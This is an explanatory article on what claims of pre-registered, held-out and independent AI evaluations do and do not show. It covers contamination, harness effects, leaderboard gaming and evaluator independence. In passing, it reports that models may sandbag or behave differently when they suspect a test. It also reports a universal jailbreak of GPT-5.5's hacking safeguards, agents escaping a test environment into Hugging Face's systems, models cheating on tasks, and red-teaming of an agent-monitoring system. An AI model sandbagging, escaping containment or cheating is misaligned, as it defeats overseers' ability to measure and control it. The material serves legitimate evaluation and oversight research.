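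| Growing cells, regular attenders only | Before unblinding | 79.7% | 62.5% | P = 0.025 |
| Combined model of all five tasks | After the results | – | – | 1.42 times the success rate with AI (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The P value is the chance of seeing an advantage for AI at least this large if AI made no difference, and researchers usually call a result significant if its P value is below 0.05. Unblinding is when the analysts learn who had the AI. An author could have led with the third row to raise alarm or reported only the first to reassure readers. Because the team had named its primary endpoint, readers know which result to treat as the main one.

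Hong and colleagues report that they registered the trial before participants started work, and a detailed analysis plan after the trial had begun but before unblinding. In the plan, they replaced the statistical test named in the original registration because that test is unreliable when very few people succeed. After the study but before unblinding, they also cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure. Participants had received only small volumes of some ingredients, and the new threshold matched what the staff could achieve.

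Both changes affect the primary endpoint, so calling the trial "pre-registered" is accurate but incomplete. The reasons for the changes are sensible, and analysts who don't know which group is which cannot easily choose a threshold that favours either. A label could read "main outcome registered before the trial; test and one threshold changed before unblinding".

By contrast, the team turned to the combined model after finding that so few people had finished. Pooling the five tasks uses more of the data, and other versions of the model gave broadly similar overall estimates. But the figure of 1.42 applies to a hypothetical typical task, and its interval runs from a moderate disadvantage to more than double the success rate. The result is best read as a hypothesis, which a future trial could test by registering the same model as its main analysis. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices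 in molecular biology?*, the trial organisation's own summary, reports no significant effect but also describes "a positive trend".

The registered result is weak evidence too. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The pre-registered finding of no significant difference therefore doesn't show that AI gave no help, because registration doesn't increase a trial's statistical power.

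The team also benefited from having predictions on record. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, so readers can see that the result was a surprise. In a METR (2026) post, a member of the trial team calls such predictions "a very useful reference point".

### Registering before the model exists

In a laboratory trial, the data don't exist when the researchers register, but a language model that has already been released can produce data at any time, so a researcher could try a hundred prompts and then register the best one. To prevent this, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers develop their method on current models, register it with a precise list of the kinds of future model that qualify, and run the main analysis on the first qualifying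 model released afterwards.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI, and presumably none were. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries and said which day had fewer calories, where they should pick the second day about half the time. They ran 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models, and counted a combination as "hacked" if the model labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

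In the review task, 17 of the 23 hacks (74%) failed on the next model, as did 32 of the 44 (73%) in the diary task. The team followed its own protocol. It registered on 25 March 2026 and ran the test on xAI's Grok 4.20, which was released six days later. Six of the seven combinations that had worked on the previous model failed. When Thomas and colleagues simulated a researcher who deliberately registered the most promising hack, the protocol still blocked at least 60% of hacks. Real effects that they added to the diary data survived on a new model about as well as in a repeat on the same model. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

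The diary result is less impressive given the full results. Of 184 usable diary results, 44 (24%) crossed the 53% line. Combinations that had crossed it on one model did so again on the next 27% of the time, so choosing them for their past success brought almost no advantage. The protocol should have this effect, but chance could explain much of it. Thomas and colleagues note that a conventional 5% significance test on 100 pairs requires a rate of 59%. Only two of the 184 results reached that rate. Many of the hacks may have been small fluctuations that would have faded in any new test. In the review task, past hacks worked again 26% of the time, compared with 12% for all combinations, so some of the advantage carried over.

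Thomas and colleagues designed the protocol for researchers who use language models as measuring instruments. A developer testing its own model has access to it long before release, so it would have to register its plan earlier, before the final version finishes training. It could try out the plan on its previous model, register it, and then run the evaluation on the new one.

### Exploration, elicitation and pilot runs

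Much of the most useful testing is unplanned. When a red-teamer gets an odd answer, they follow it up with prompts that nobody could have listed in advance. In *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, Jessica Hullman describes watching six doctoral students try a registration form for machine-learning studies. One realised that some of their earlier work identifying certain behaviours in language models would have been hard to register because it was exploratory. Carro and colleagues accept that PREP-Eval can be counterproductive for purely exploratory work.

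Testers can explore freely, report what they find as exploration, and register a separate test of anything that a safety claim will rest on. In Vaccaro's template, researchers state which analyses are exploratory and which are confirmatory. A dangerous answer that a red-teamer finds by chance is still real, even if nobody planned the search. Registration matters more when the team reports that it found nothing, because readers then need to know how hard it had intended to look. Even without a list of prompts, a red team can register its hours, its access to the model and what will count as a successful attack.

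Elicitation is harder to pre-register because it has to adapt to the model. The protocol of Thomas and colleagues works to the extent that prompts tuned to one model fail on the next. The same effect would cause a capability test with prompts fixed too early to underestimate the new model and give false reassurance. Testers could instead register a minimum level of effort and a procedure for improving the prompts.

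Researchers fill in Hullman's form twice. They describe the problem, data and measures before training a model, and the final method after training but before opening the test data. An evaluation team could likewise tune its prompts on practice questions, register the final versions, and then run the test questions once. Carro and colleagues similarly recommend separating the tests used to check progress from those used on the finished model.

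Companies also typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, according to the METR post, and four new frontier models came out while the biology trial was running. PREP-Eval is poorly suited to very short deadlines, as its designers say. But a developer that repeats a test on every model can write the plan once, publish it and date any later changes. The UK AI Security Institute says it uses pre-registration to speed up its evaluations, according to Carro and colleagues.

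The most serious weakness of pre-registration is that a developer can run the whole test in private, see that the model passes, and only then register. Vaccaro proposes requiring researchers to disclose their pilot history, including how many prompts they tried, on which models, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Trying 15 prompts is normal when developing a test, but readers should know about it. Registries also have some defences against people who file many plans and reveal only one. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicates, while the Open Science Framework makes every plan public after an embargo.

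These measures still depend on people being truthful about what they had already run. Hullman calls pre-registration "an honor system" and warns against treating it as a mark of good science. Three of her six students, just after having its purpose explained to them, described steps they might take after a poor result, such as retuning the model and trying the test data again. Those steps could have made the final score misleading if they went unreported. A developer can give stronger assurance by letting somebody else keep the final test questions until the plan is on file, so that it cannot practice on them first.

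## What does a claim of held-out test data show?

When evaluators call test questions "held out", they may mean any of four things:

- The developer did not train the model on the questions.
- The developer's staff have not seen them.
- The public cannot read them.
- Nobody has used them to score earlier versions of the model.

A company that writes a private test and keeps it out of training can truthfully call the questions held out in the first and third senses, even if its staff know every question and run the test weekly.

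### Questions the model has already seen

One sign of contamination is that a model does much better on old questions than on new ones of similar difficulty. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite a 2023 check in which GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, but none of ten recent ones. The sample was small and the model is now old. More recent evidence comes from testing whether models can recite the answers.

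SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a bug report and the old code, and its fix has to pass tests that it can't see. But the projects and their original fixes are public, so a developer that trains a model on public code may also train it on the answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes using GPT-5 to question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or the exact task description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for hints.

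The recitations prove exposure, but they don't show how much it raised the scores. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that wasn't in the bug report, and in its written reasoning, the model recalled it from the software's release notes. If exposure explained all 31 solutions, it would account for about six percentage points of GPT-5.2's score. The best score on the benchmark had risen by six points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

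Many of the tests were also faulty. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, did not solve consistently, and they found serious problems in at least 59.4%. Some tests required a particular function name that the task description left out, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for. OpenAI chose these tasks because they were hard, so the percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but about 82 of the 500 tasks were still faulty. A model that solved every other task without prior exposure to the benchmark would score about 84%, plus any lucky guesses, so a much higher score would suggest exposure more than skill.

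Exposure raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so a reader can't tell whether 80.9% is too high or too low. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and the research institute Epoch AI marks it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI now recommends the public part of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The same questioning also revealed some contamination there, but it was rarer and milder.

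### Scoring too many versions

A developer can overfit to test questions it has never seen if it gets enough scores back. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this adaptive overfitting. The developer repeatedly adjusts the model, checks the score and keeps the changes that raise it. Suppose a developer runs 20 versions of a model on a hidden test of 200 questions, and each version would get half of all possible questions right. Chance alone would typically move a score by about 3.5 points, so the best of the 20 scores would average about 57% if the versions' errors were independent. In practice, the versions would make similar mistakes, so the best score would be lower, though still inflated by chance.

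Even a constant supply of new questions doesn't prevent this. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors type a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about two million of these contests and found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

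LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that any company may submit as many versions as the site has capacity for, and argues that one of the differences reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, between scores of 1069 and 1054, is within the margin of error. That is a fair point about whether one version was really better, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that publishes the best of many noisy scores benefits from that error.

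The April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still lets companies test several versions of a model privately. If a score includes votes from before the model's release, Arena now marks it as preliminary until enough new votes come in. The new votes played no part in choosing the version, so they remove the advantage of a lucky score. They don't remove the advantage of tuning a model to the tastes of Arena's users. Arena still gives companies conversation data from their private tests, and such data can help with that tuning. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a test drawn from Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

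### FrontierMath and the "strongly held out" problems

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI built with money from OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them and has the solutions to most of them. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement and did not have it when it announced the benchmark in November 2024. Epoch got permission shortly before OpenAI announced o3, which set a record on the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch then disclosed the partnership, but it did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them until after people complained. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about the arrangement.

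OpenAI employees had publicly described the problems as "strongly held out". Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch, replying to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, said that this matched his understanding and that the company had made a "verbal agreement" not to train on them. OpenAI staff have also denied using the problems to guide o3's development. The description may therefore have been accurate in the sense that the problems weren't used to build the model, though no outsider could check. But OpenAI had the problems and their solutions, so they were not held out from the company itself.

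At the time of its clarification, Epoch AI was finishing a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the answers. This would prevent OpenAI from training on the solutions or marking its own attempts against them. But its staff could still solve the problems themselves, or train a model on similar ones. The set should therefore be labelled "solutions held out".

### The same hidden games, two scores

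The non-profit ARC Prize hides its puzzles in a stronger sense. ARC-AGI-3, its latest benchmark, consists of small games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal. Some games are public and a few trusted parties hold a fully private set, but the scores for leading commercial models come from a third set that ARC Prize calls "semi-private". Those models run on their developers' servers, so every test sends the games there. ARC Prize requires the companies to agree not to keep the data, accepts that some may leak anyway, and releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year.

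ARC Prize also compares scores on the public and semi-private sets. Developers can practise on the public tasks, so if the gap between the two scores narrows over time, the hidden tasks may be leaking. This warning is useful but imprecise, because the gap also narrows when a model solves nearly everything, and the sets differ in difficulty to begin with. Before verifying an outside submission, ARC Prize requires the two scores to be within 3 percentage points of each other for ARC-AGI-2 but allows 15 for ARC-AGI-3, where a small leak could easily go unnoticed.

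Even though the games were kept secret, GPT-6 Astra's score on them varied widely with the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores on the semi-private set of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories. With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 35.2% with the Standard harness and 96.7% with the Provider Adapter harness.

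TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news coverage, including TNW's own launch story, often compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with 62.7%. Sol's figure may also have been misleadingly low, because the harness threw away Sol's private reasoning after every move, according to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*.

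The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, but to judge a claim that a model lacks a dangerous skill, readers need the result from the best harness a determined user could build. A developer could make such a claim look stronger by reporting only the Standard score.

### What to put on the label

A useful label would show who owns the test items, who has seen them, and whether those people also saw the answers. It would also show how many times the developer has received a score on the items and whether they pass through its servers during testing. The number of scores is the hardest of these to find, but readers can at least learn whether the developer is able to score its own models.

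| Test set | Owner | What the developer can see beforehand | Can it score itself? | Do its servers receive the items? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, most of OpenAI's 300 problems | OpenAI | Problems and solutions | Yes | OpenAI already has them |
| FrontierMath, 50-problem holdout | OpenAI | Problems only | Not without the solutions | OpenAI already has the problems |
| ARC-AGI-3, semi-private set | ARC Prize | Neither tasks nor answers | No | Yes, under an agreement not to keep them |
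| SWE-bench Verified | Public | Everything | Yes | Anyone can download them |

A label for the first row could read: "The developer owns these problems and has most of the solutions. It has agreed verbally not to train on them." These two sentences would give readers a very different impression from "strongly held out".

The answers should come from records of the particular test. ARC Prize's policy caps the cost of a semi-private run at $10,000, but its results list Astra runs costing between $17,332 and $49,791. There may be a good reason for the difference, but a label filled in from the policy would have been wrong about the cost.

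### Would hidden tests change what developers build?

Developers can also prepare for a type of question without seeing any test items. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, analyse this as a competition in which companies decide where to focus their post-training, the tuning that follows a model's main training. If companies know that a safety test consists of English multiple-choice questions, they have little reason to work on other languages or longer conversations.

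Truong, Wang and colleagues argue in *Strategic Evaluation* that an evaluator can counter this by choosing tasks at random and keeping them secret. In their model, an evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society, and a developer wants the highest score. They prove that no fixed, published set of tasks can be relied on to make the developer prepare for anything outside it. If the evaluator draws one task at random from a hidden set, the developer does best by preparing for everything it thinks might come up, including tasks the evaluator has never thought of.

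The advantage wears off as the developer learns what the evaluator tends to ask. If the evaluator reveals *k* tasks in each of *t* rounds and *N* tasks matter in total, the upper limit on the harm from narrow preparation grows in proportion to *kt* / (*kt* + *N*). With 400 tasks that matter, revealing four a round brings this limit to 9% of its maximum after ten rounds, and revealing 32 a round brings it to 44%. But a score based on four tasks is much noisier than one based on 32. The evaluator has more room to reveal tasks if it keeps finding gaps in its coverage, for instance through users' complaints, and adds tasks to fill them. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, the worst approach was to publish everything and rarely update it, which they say many benchmarks do by default.

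The argument depends on what the developer believes. In this model, a company has no reason to prepare for a danger if it correctly guesses that the evaluator has overlooked it. Another simulation, in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), suggests that the effect on developers may be small. Private holdouts narrowed the gap between a model's score and its usefulness to customers on most benchmarks and widened it on a few. Almost all of the change in the gap (93% to 96% in one version) came from scoring the same abilities differently, and the models' abilities did not measurably change on 11 of 13 benchmarks. Both results come from simulated developers, but together they suggest that hidden tests are more promising as a way to get accurate scores than as a way to get better models.

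### Checking questions that outsiders can't read

Outsiders can't check the quality of secret questions. Epoch AI's June 2026 update to FrontierMath, for example, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and only 12 of the 338 problems in the current set are public. Secrecy can also make a conflict of interest harder to judge. Scale AI runs private leaderboards and sells training data to AI developers, and Truong and colleagues warn that its test questions may resemble the data its customers have bought.

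One proposal is to keep the questions and answers private but publish what the test measures, how it works and the evidence that it measures the right thing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has long tested face-recognition software in roughly this way, with secret images and detailed public reports. Outsiders can then criticise the method, but they still have to trust that the hidden questions follow it.

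Three remedies reduce the trust required. An outside auditor can read the questions under a confidentiality agreement, though a label should state what the auditor examined. ARC Prize's academic panel, for example, reviews its policy and methods but not each result. Evaluators can also publish sample questions, as STREAM recommends, or retire old questions and publish them so that anyone can look for errors. A hash published before testing would show that nobody had altered the retired questions since. Retiring questions costs money because somebody has to write replacements, and it reveals errors only after people have relied on the scores.

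### When a model recognises the test

All these precautions keep the questions from the developer or out of the training data, but a model could still work out from the style of an unfamiliar question that it is probably being tested. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) catalogues ways in which models might act strategically, including "capability sandbagging", where a model deliberately does badly to avoid the restrictions that a high score would bring. A model could also refuse dangerous requests when it suspects a test and comply at other times.

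The catalogue describes the behaviour without measuring how common it is. The warning signs it lists include correct reasoning followed by a deliberately wrong answer, uneven results on equally hard tasks, and lower scores on tests than in real work. Evaluators can look for the first two in the test records, but for the third they also need evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

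## What does a claim of independent testing show?

Outside testers often need the developer's help to find out whether a model suspected a test. Apollo Research, a group that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, gave GPT-5.5 the impression that high scores might block its release or lead OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its written reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an evaluation, compared with 0% in a comparison set. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes the test and notes that Apollo has had access to such reasoning since GPT-5. Without that access, Apollo could have reported only the correct answers.

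Apollo is a separate organisation with its own methods, yet it did this work with material that OpenAI chose to share. Much outside testing depends on the developer in some such way. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that the leading developers largely control the whole process, from the choice of tests to the release of results. To show how much control the developer had in a particular case, a report would need to answer five questions:

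- Who chose the tests and the rules for scoring them?
- Who ran them?
- Who paid, and did the developer pick the tester?
- Who interpreted the results?
- Who could delay, edit or block publication?

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds another question, whether the evaluators could repeat and continue the work afterwards. It applies its questions to Kenya's part in a joint exercise on testing AI agents. Kenya got its access through the exercise, and the public record doesn't state how long that access lasted or whether Kenya could renew it. Even a government's testers may therefore be unable to check their own result a year later.

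### Two reports from 2026

The UK AI Security Institute tested whether attackers could get past GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Its experts found a "universal jailbreak", a single pattern of attack that worked across all the malicious requests in the test. They then built software to apply the pattern automatically over long tasks. The institute developed the attack itself, but OpenAI had supplied the requests, according to OpenAI's playbook.

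That division of work matters little here because the safeguards failed, and a successful attack is evidence of a weakness no matter who wrote the requests. If the safeguards had held, readers would have needed to know how OpenAI chose the list, since a developer could leave out the kinds of request that its safeguards handle badly.

The other report came from METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups that investigated how OpenAI's agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the investigators' six days at OpenAI in July and August. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to give a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

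A summary could fairly describe both UK AISI's test and the METR and Redwood investigation as external testing. UK AISI, a government team, tested how well a product's safeguards resist attack, using the developer's list of requests. METR and Redwood reconstructed what a particular group of agents had done, working in the developer's offices with the records it let them see. Neither would support a general claim that outsiders had found GPT-5.5 or OpenAI's internal controls to be safe.

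Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators state the limits of every finding by naming the version tested, the permitted uses, the connected tools and anything left out of the review. A new version of the model, or a new use for it, would need another review. Under this rule, "independently tested" could never apply to a company or a family of models, as it easily does in an announcement.

### Checking the developer's work or doing something new

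Developers use "third-party assessment" for several kinds of work, and the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three. In confirmation, outsiders check the developer's tests by rerunning them, reviewing the methods, or assessing whether the conclusion follows from the results. In robustness assessment, they use their own methods or attack the safeguards. In supplementation, they provide the developer with expertise or extra staff, which the Forum says is less about evaluating safety claims.

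How much an outside test should reassure a reader depends on which of these jobs the outsiders did. Suppose again that a reader puts the chance of a dangerous capability at 20% and that the developer's test catches it half the time, so a pass lowers the chance to 11%. An outsider who reruns the same questions in the same way will miss whatever the developer missed. A second pass then leaves the estimate at 11%, although the reader can be surer that the developer ran the test properly and reported it honestly. If the outsider instead writes a new test that also catches the capability half the time, and the two tests miss it for unrelated reasons, passing both lowers the chance to about 6%. Real tests tend to share some blind spots, so the chance would probably be between 6% and 11%.

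OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) also has three categories, which don't exactly match the Forum's. Outside laboratories may run their own evaluations, reviewers may examine OpenAI's methods, and specialists may try the model on tasks from their field and fill in a survey. OpenAI used the second approach when it released its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and retrain. Its staff retrained a model to be as dangerous as they could make it, and outsiders reviewed the method and results over several weeks. OpenAI changed its final procedure in response and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

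OpenAI's reason for not asking the reviewers to repeat the work is plausible. Few organisations outside the big companies have the equipment or skills for it. But the reviewers were judging an experiment that OpenAI designed and ran, so "externally reviewed" would be more accurate than "externally tested".

The Forum uses the term third-party assessment most loosely when it describes open-ended assessment, in which testers choose their own methods. It says this can also involve a company's internal assessors if they are "sufficiently independent" of the teams that did the original tests. A separate internal team may well catch mistakes, but its members still work for the developer, and a reader who saw their work labeled third-party assessment would assume they didn't.

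### AEF-1 and SecureBio

The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members are organisations that test AI, has a standard called AEF-1 for how evaluators should work. SecureBio, the biosecurity group behind the Virology Capabilities Test, helped write the standard and has published an account of how it meets key examples from it.

| AEF-1 heading | What SecureBio says it does |
|---|---|
| Sufficient access and resources | Tests a version as close as possible to the one for release, and asks for versions without safety filters or safety training. States which versions it had, and says so publicly if its access was too limited. |
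| Conflicts of interest | Asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no money for other work. Discloses either arrangement, and never accepts funding that depends on the results. |
| Analytic autonomy | Chooses its methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public reports. Developers see a report in advance so that they can point out confidential business information. |
| Transparent methods and results | Lists the tests, tools, settings and scores, how long it had the model, and any effect of limited access on its judgement. |
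| Sensitive information | Withholds dangerous details and protected intellectual property. Does not let developers remove unfavourable findings, and says whether any omission materially affects the conclusions. |

A reader can answer most of the five questions directly from these practices. Under the access rule, SecureBio can only ask for an unfiltered model, and the developer can refuse. But the reader would learn of the refusal and could treat a good result from the filtered version with more caution.

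SecureBio has also adopted some practices beyond AEF-1 for dealing with the problems of held-out data. It keeps one set of tasks that it shares with nobody and regularly compares a model's scores on that set with its scores on the others. When it runs private tests for a developer, it withholds the solutions and reports only summary statistics so that the developer can't work out which tasks to practise. It publishes corrections to its reports and promises a dated log of changes to its practices.

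When SecureBio judges public disclosure appropriate, it also publishes its own report or statement beside the developer's, to prevent the developer from taking its findings out of context. If no SecureBio report appears, a reader can't tell whether SecureBio found nothing worth reporting, withheld something because it was dangerous, or never tested the model.

### What the contract allows

An evaluator's principles count for less if it has signed a contract that overrides them. OpenAI's 2025 account of external testing includes what it calls illustrative excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. One lets a tester use its work in research publications only after submitting them to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing". OpenAI says it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it lists reports by METR, Apollo and the security firm Irregular that were published after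 such a review. The excerpt doesn't limit OpenAI to those two grounds.

Under the same excerpt, the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released to the public are confidential. A tester's results on an early version may become easier to publish once OpenAI releases that version. But companies don't normally release the version that answers every harmful request, so results from it would stay confidential unless OpenAI agreed to disclose them. Those results often matter most to a claim that a model lacks a dangerous skill.

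Another excerpt makes the contract's terms confidential too, so a tester bound by it would need OpenAI's permission to tell readers how much control over publication it had given up. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the clauses, since readers usually can't see a contract that shows who could edit a report.

OpenAI's clauses conflict with SecureBio's rules if OpenAI uses its approval to withhold unfavorable results, but not if it uses approval only to protect secrets and correct mistakes. Contracts may also differ between testers. A label could state the terms in two sentences: "The tester chose the methods and wrote the report. The developer covered the costs, and publication required its approval."

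OpenAI's 2026 playbook recommends what outside reports should state, but following it would not produce such a label, because the details it recommends for future standards leave out who paid and who could change the text. The recommended details are the claim under test, the model version, the tools and safeguards, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for errors such as contamination. Most reports would improve by including them.

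### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues have the most developed proposal for a graded label of this kind, called AI Assurance Levels, and they recommend which companies should aim for which level.

| Level | What separates it from the level below | What confidence it should support | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | – | Limited conclusions about a particular system, largely on the company's information | All frontier AI, as a baseline |
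| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, a broader look at the company's risks | Conclusions about risks across the company as well as in one system | The companies closest to the state of the art, as a near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, with continuous monitoring | High confidence across systems and internal processes | Pilots, once the methods exist |
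| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to expose serious deception by the company | Auditors can rule out "materially significant deception" | Pilots, after AAL-3 |

Brundage and colleagues use "frontier" to mean systems no more than a year behind the best available. The Decoder reports that the top level should be "treaty-grade", meaning strong enough for governments to base international agreements on. Meeting that standard is much harder than reassuring a customer, because a state that wanted to cheat might put great effort into deceiving the inspectors.

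Press coverage of the proposal can make current testing look better than it is. Fortune (2026) likened the lowest level, AAL-1, to the external evaluations that AI companies already have, and The Decoder wrote that it roughly matches the current state. But Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 "the peak of current practices" and say that most outside assessments today rely on public information and publicly accessible products. Many evaluations that a developer could now describe as independent would therefore fall short of AAL-1.

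The levels come with rules on independence. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships with the company and work under standard terms, so that companies could not shop around for a lenient auditor. People moving between an AI company and an auditor would have to observe a waiting period. Auditors would define their own measures rather than only checking the ones the company preferred. A conclusion would lapse automatically once its assumptions no longer held, which could happen within days or weeks, so a badge showing "AAL-2" would need a date and a version number.

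Real engagements may be hard to place on the scale. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues call it the first assessment of this kind inside a leading AI company. The employee had much more access than a typical AAL-1 audit would involve, but one person working on one system for three weeks could not provide the months of work or the company-wide view expected at AAL-2. Readers would learn more from a one-sentence description of the work than from either grade.

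Several of the proposal's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate, certify or insure AI systems, and Brundage's institute, AVERI, launched alongside the paper to promote such audits. These co-authors know the practical obstacles better than most, and some of their employers could gain work if companies adopted the levels. The paper notes that being listed as an author doesn't imply endorsement of every claim.

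### Evaluators inside the company

METR's work at Anthropic has become a model for what Charnock and colleagues call embedded assessment, in which independent evaluators get access to staff, systems and documents much as employees do. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators can't check some claims from outside the company. For example, a company's monitoring of its own agents depends on software that it can't safely copy and send to a testing group.

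Kalkar and colleagues oppose this approach because they fear that embedding will make evaluation on the company's terms seem normal and leave the public with a version of independence that mainly serves developers. Kalkar and Chowdhury both work for a testing organisation, but the concern doesn't depend on that. An evaluator who works alongside a company's staff and needs its goodwill to return next month has reason to avoid a dispute over one paragraph of a report.

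Charnock and colleagues try to address the problem by setting the terms of an evaluation in advance. Evaluators would get any information they asked for unless the company gave a specific reason to refuse. They would publish detailed reports at least every quarter and keep editorial control, while the company would have a narrow right to remove sensitive material. Any removal that affected the conclusions would be disclosed in the report. The Frontier Model Forum instead recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need.

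These terms greatly affect what readers learn. Charnock and colleagues list four kinds of disclosure that could follow an embedded assessment: nothing, a statement that it took place, a summary, or a full report. An embedded evaluator could therefore learn far more than an outside tester but be free to publish less.

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access, and the heads of xAI and Microsoft expressed general support. The AI Evaluator Forum has endorsed the practice and set out minimum conditions for it. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has since worked with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice, and that tensions over publishing findings have already appeared. The two engagements so far were short and narrow in scope, so there is little evidence yet on how continuous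 access would work.

### Independent testers can be wrong

A tester with no ties to a developer may still run a poor test. The Frontier Model Forum says that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that few people know both AI testing and a field such as biology. The Forum represents developers, but Brundage and colleagues, who want far more outside auditing, also consider the shortage of auditors an urgent problem.

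Elicitation is especially hard for outside testers, because the developer usually knows best how to get strong results from its own model. The harness affected GPT-5.5's results, as it did GPT-6 Astra's game scores. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's long hacking exercises when the harness could compress earlier work. An outside team that left this feature out would produce a falsely reassuring report, even though the report was independent.

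OpenAI now advises evaluators on getting the best performance from its models, and asks them to run at least one baseline with Codex, its coding tool. This should make tests more sensitive, but it also gives OpenAI some influence over the method. Evaluators should therefore report which advice they followed and whether they tried anything else.

Scoring also takes skill. METR first calculated a time horizon of roughly 13 hours for GPT-5.4, then lowered it to about 6 hours after people reviewed the successful runs and discounted those in which the model had cheated. A less careful outsider with the same tasks and access would have published the higher figure. Short deadlines make such mistakes more likely, because a team with a few days may have to skip the review.

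Brundage and colleagues propose two checks on testers' competence. One is an accreditation scheme with specialist certificates, so that a group accredited for cybersecurity would not automatically count as qualified in biology. The other is an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke a poor auditor's accreditation, modelled on the PCAOB, the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. With either check, a label could include information about the tester's competence, which none of the five questions covers.

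### Who should pay

Evaluators are funded in several ways, each with a drawback. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in credits for using its models, and says that some decline. It never makes payment depend on the result, and SecureBio has the same rule. This removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results, but a group that relies on developers for income could still reasonably fear that a harsh report would mean fewer future invitations.

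METR is funded by donations, so its income avoids that pressure. It refuses payment from the companies whose models it tests but still depends on them for model access and free usage, and it discloses conflicts of interest that it can't remove. Donations are also an uncertain source of funding for a whole industry of testers, and an article in Tech Policy Press calls philanthropic support "unpredictable and insufficient".

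The article proposes that the leading companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would convene its founding members and provide the initial money. If the fund, rather than each developer, chose and paid the evaluator, a company could no longer reward a friendly tester with more work. The Forum is an awkward host, though, because it belongs to the companies being tested. Those companies would need to hand grant decisions to people they could not remove.

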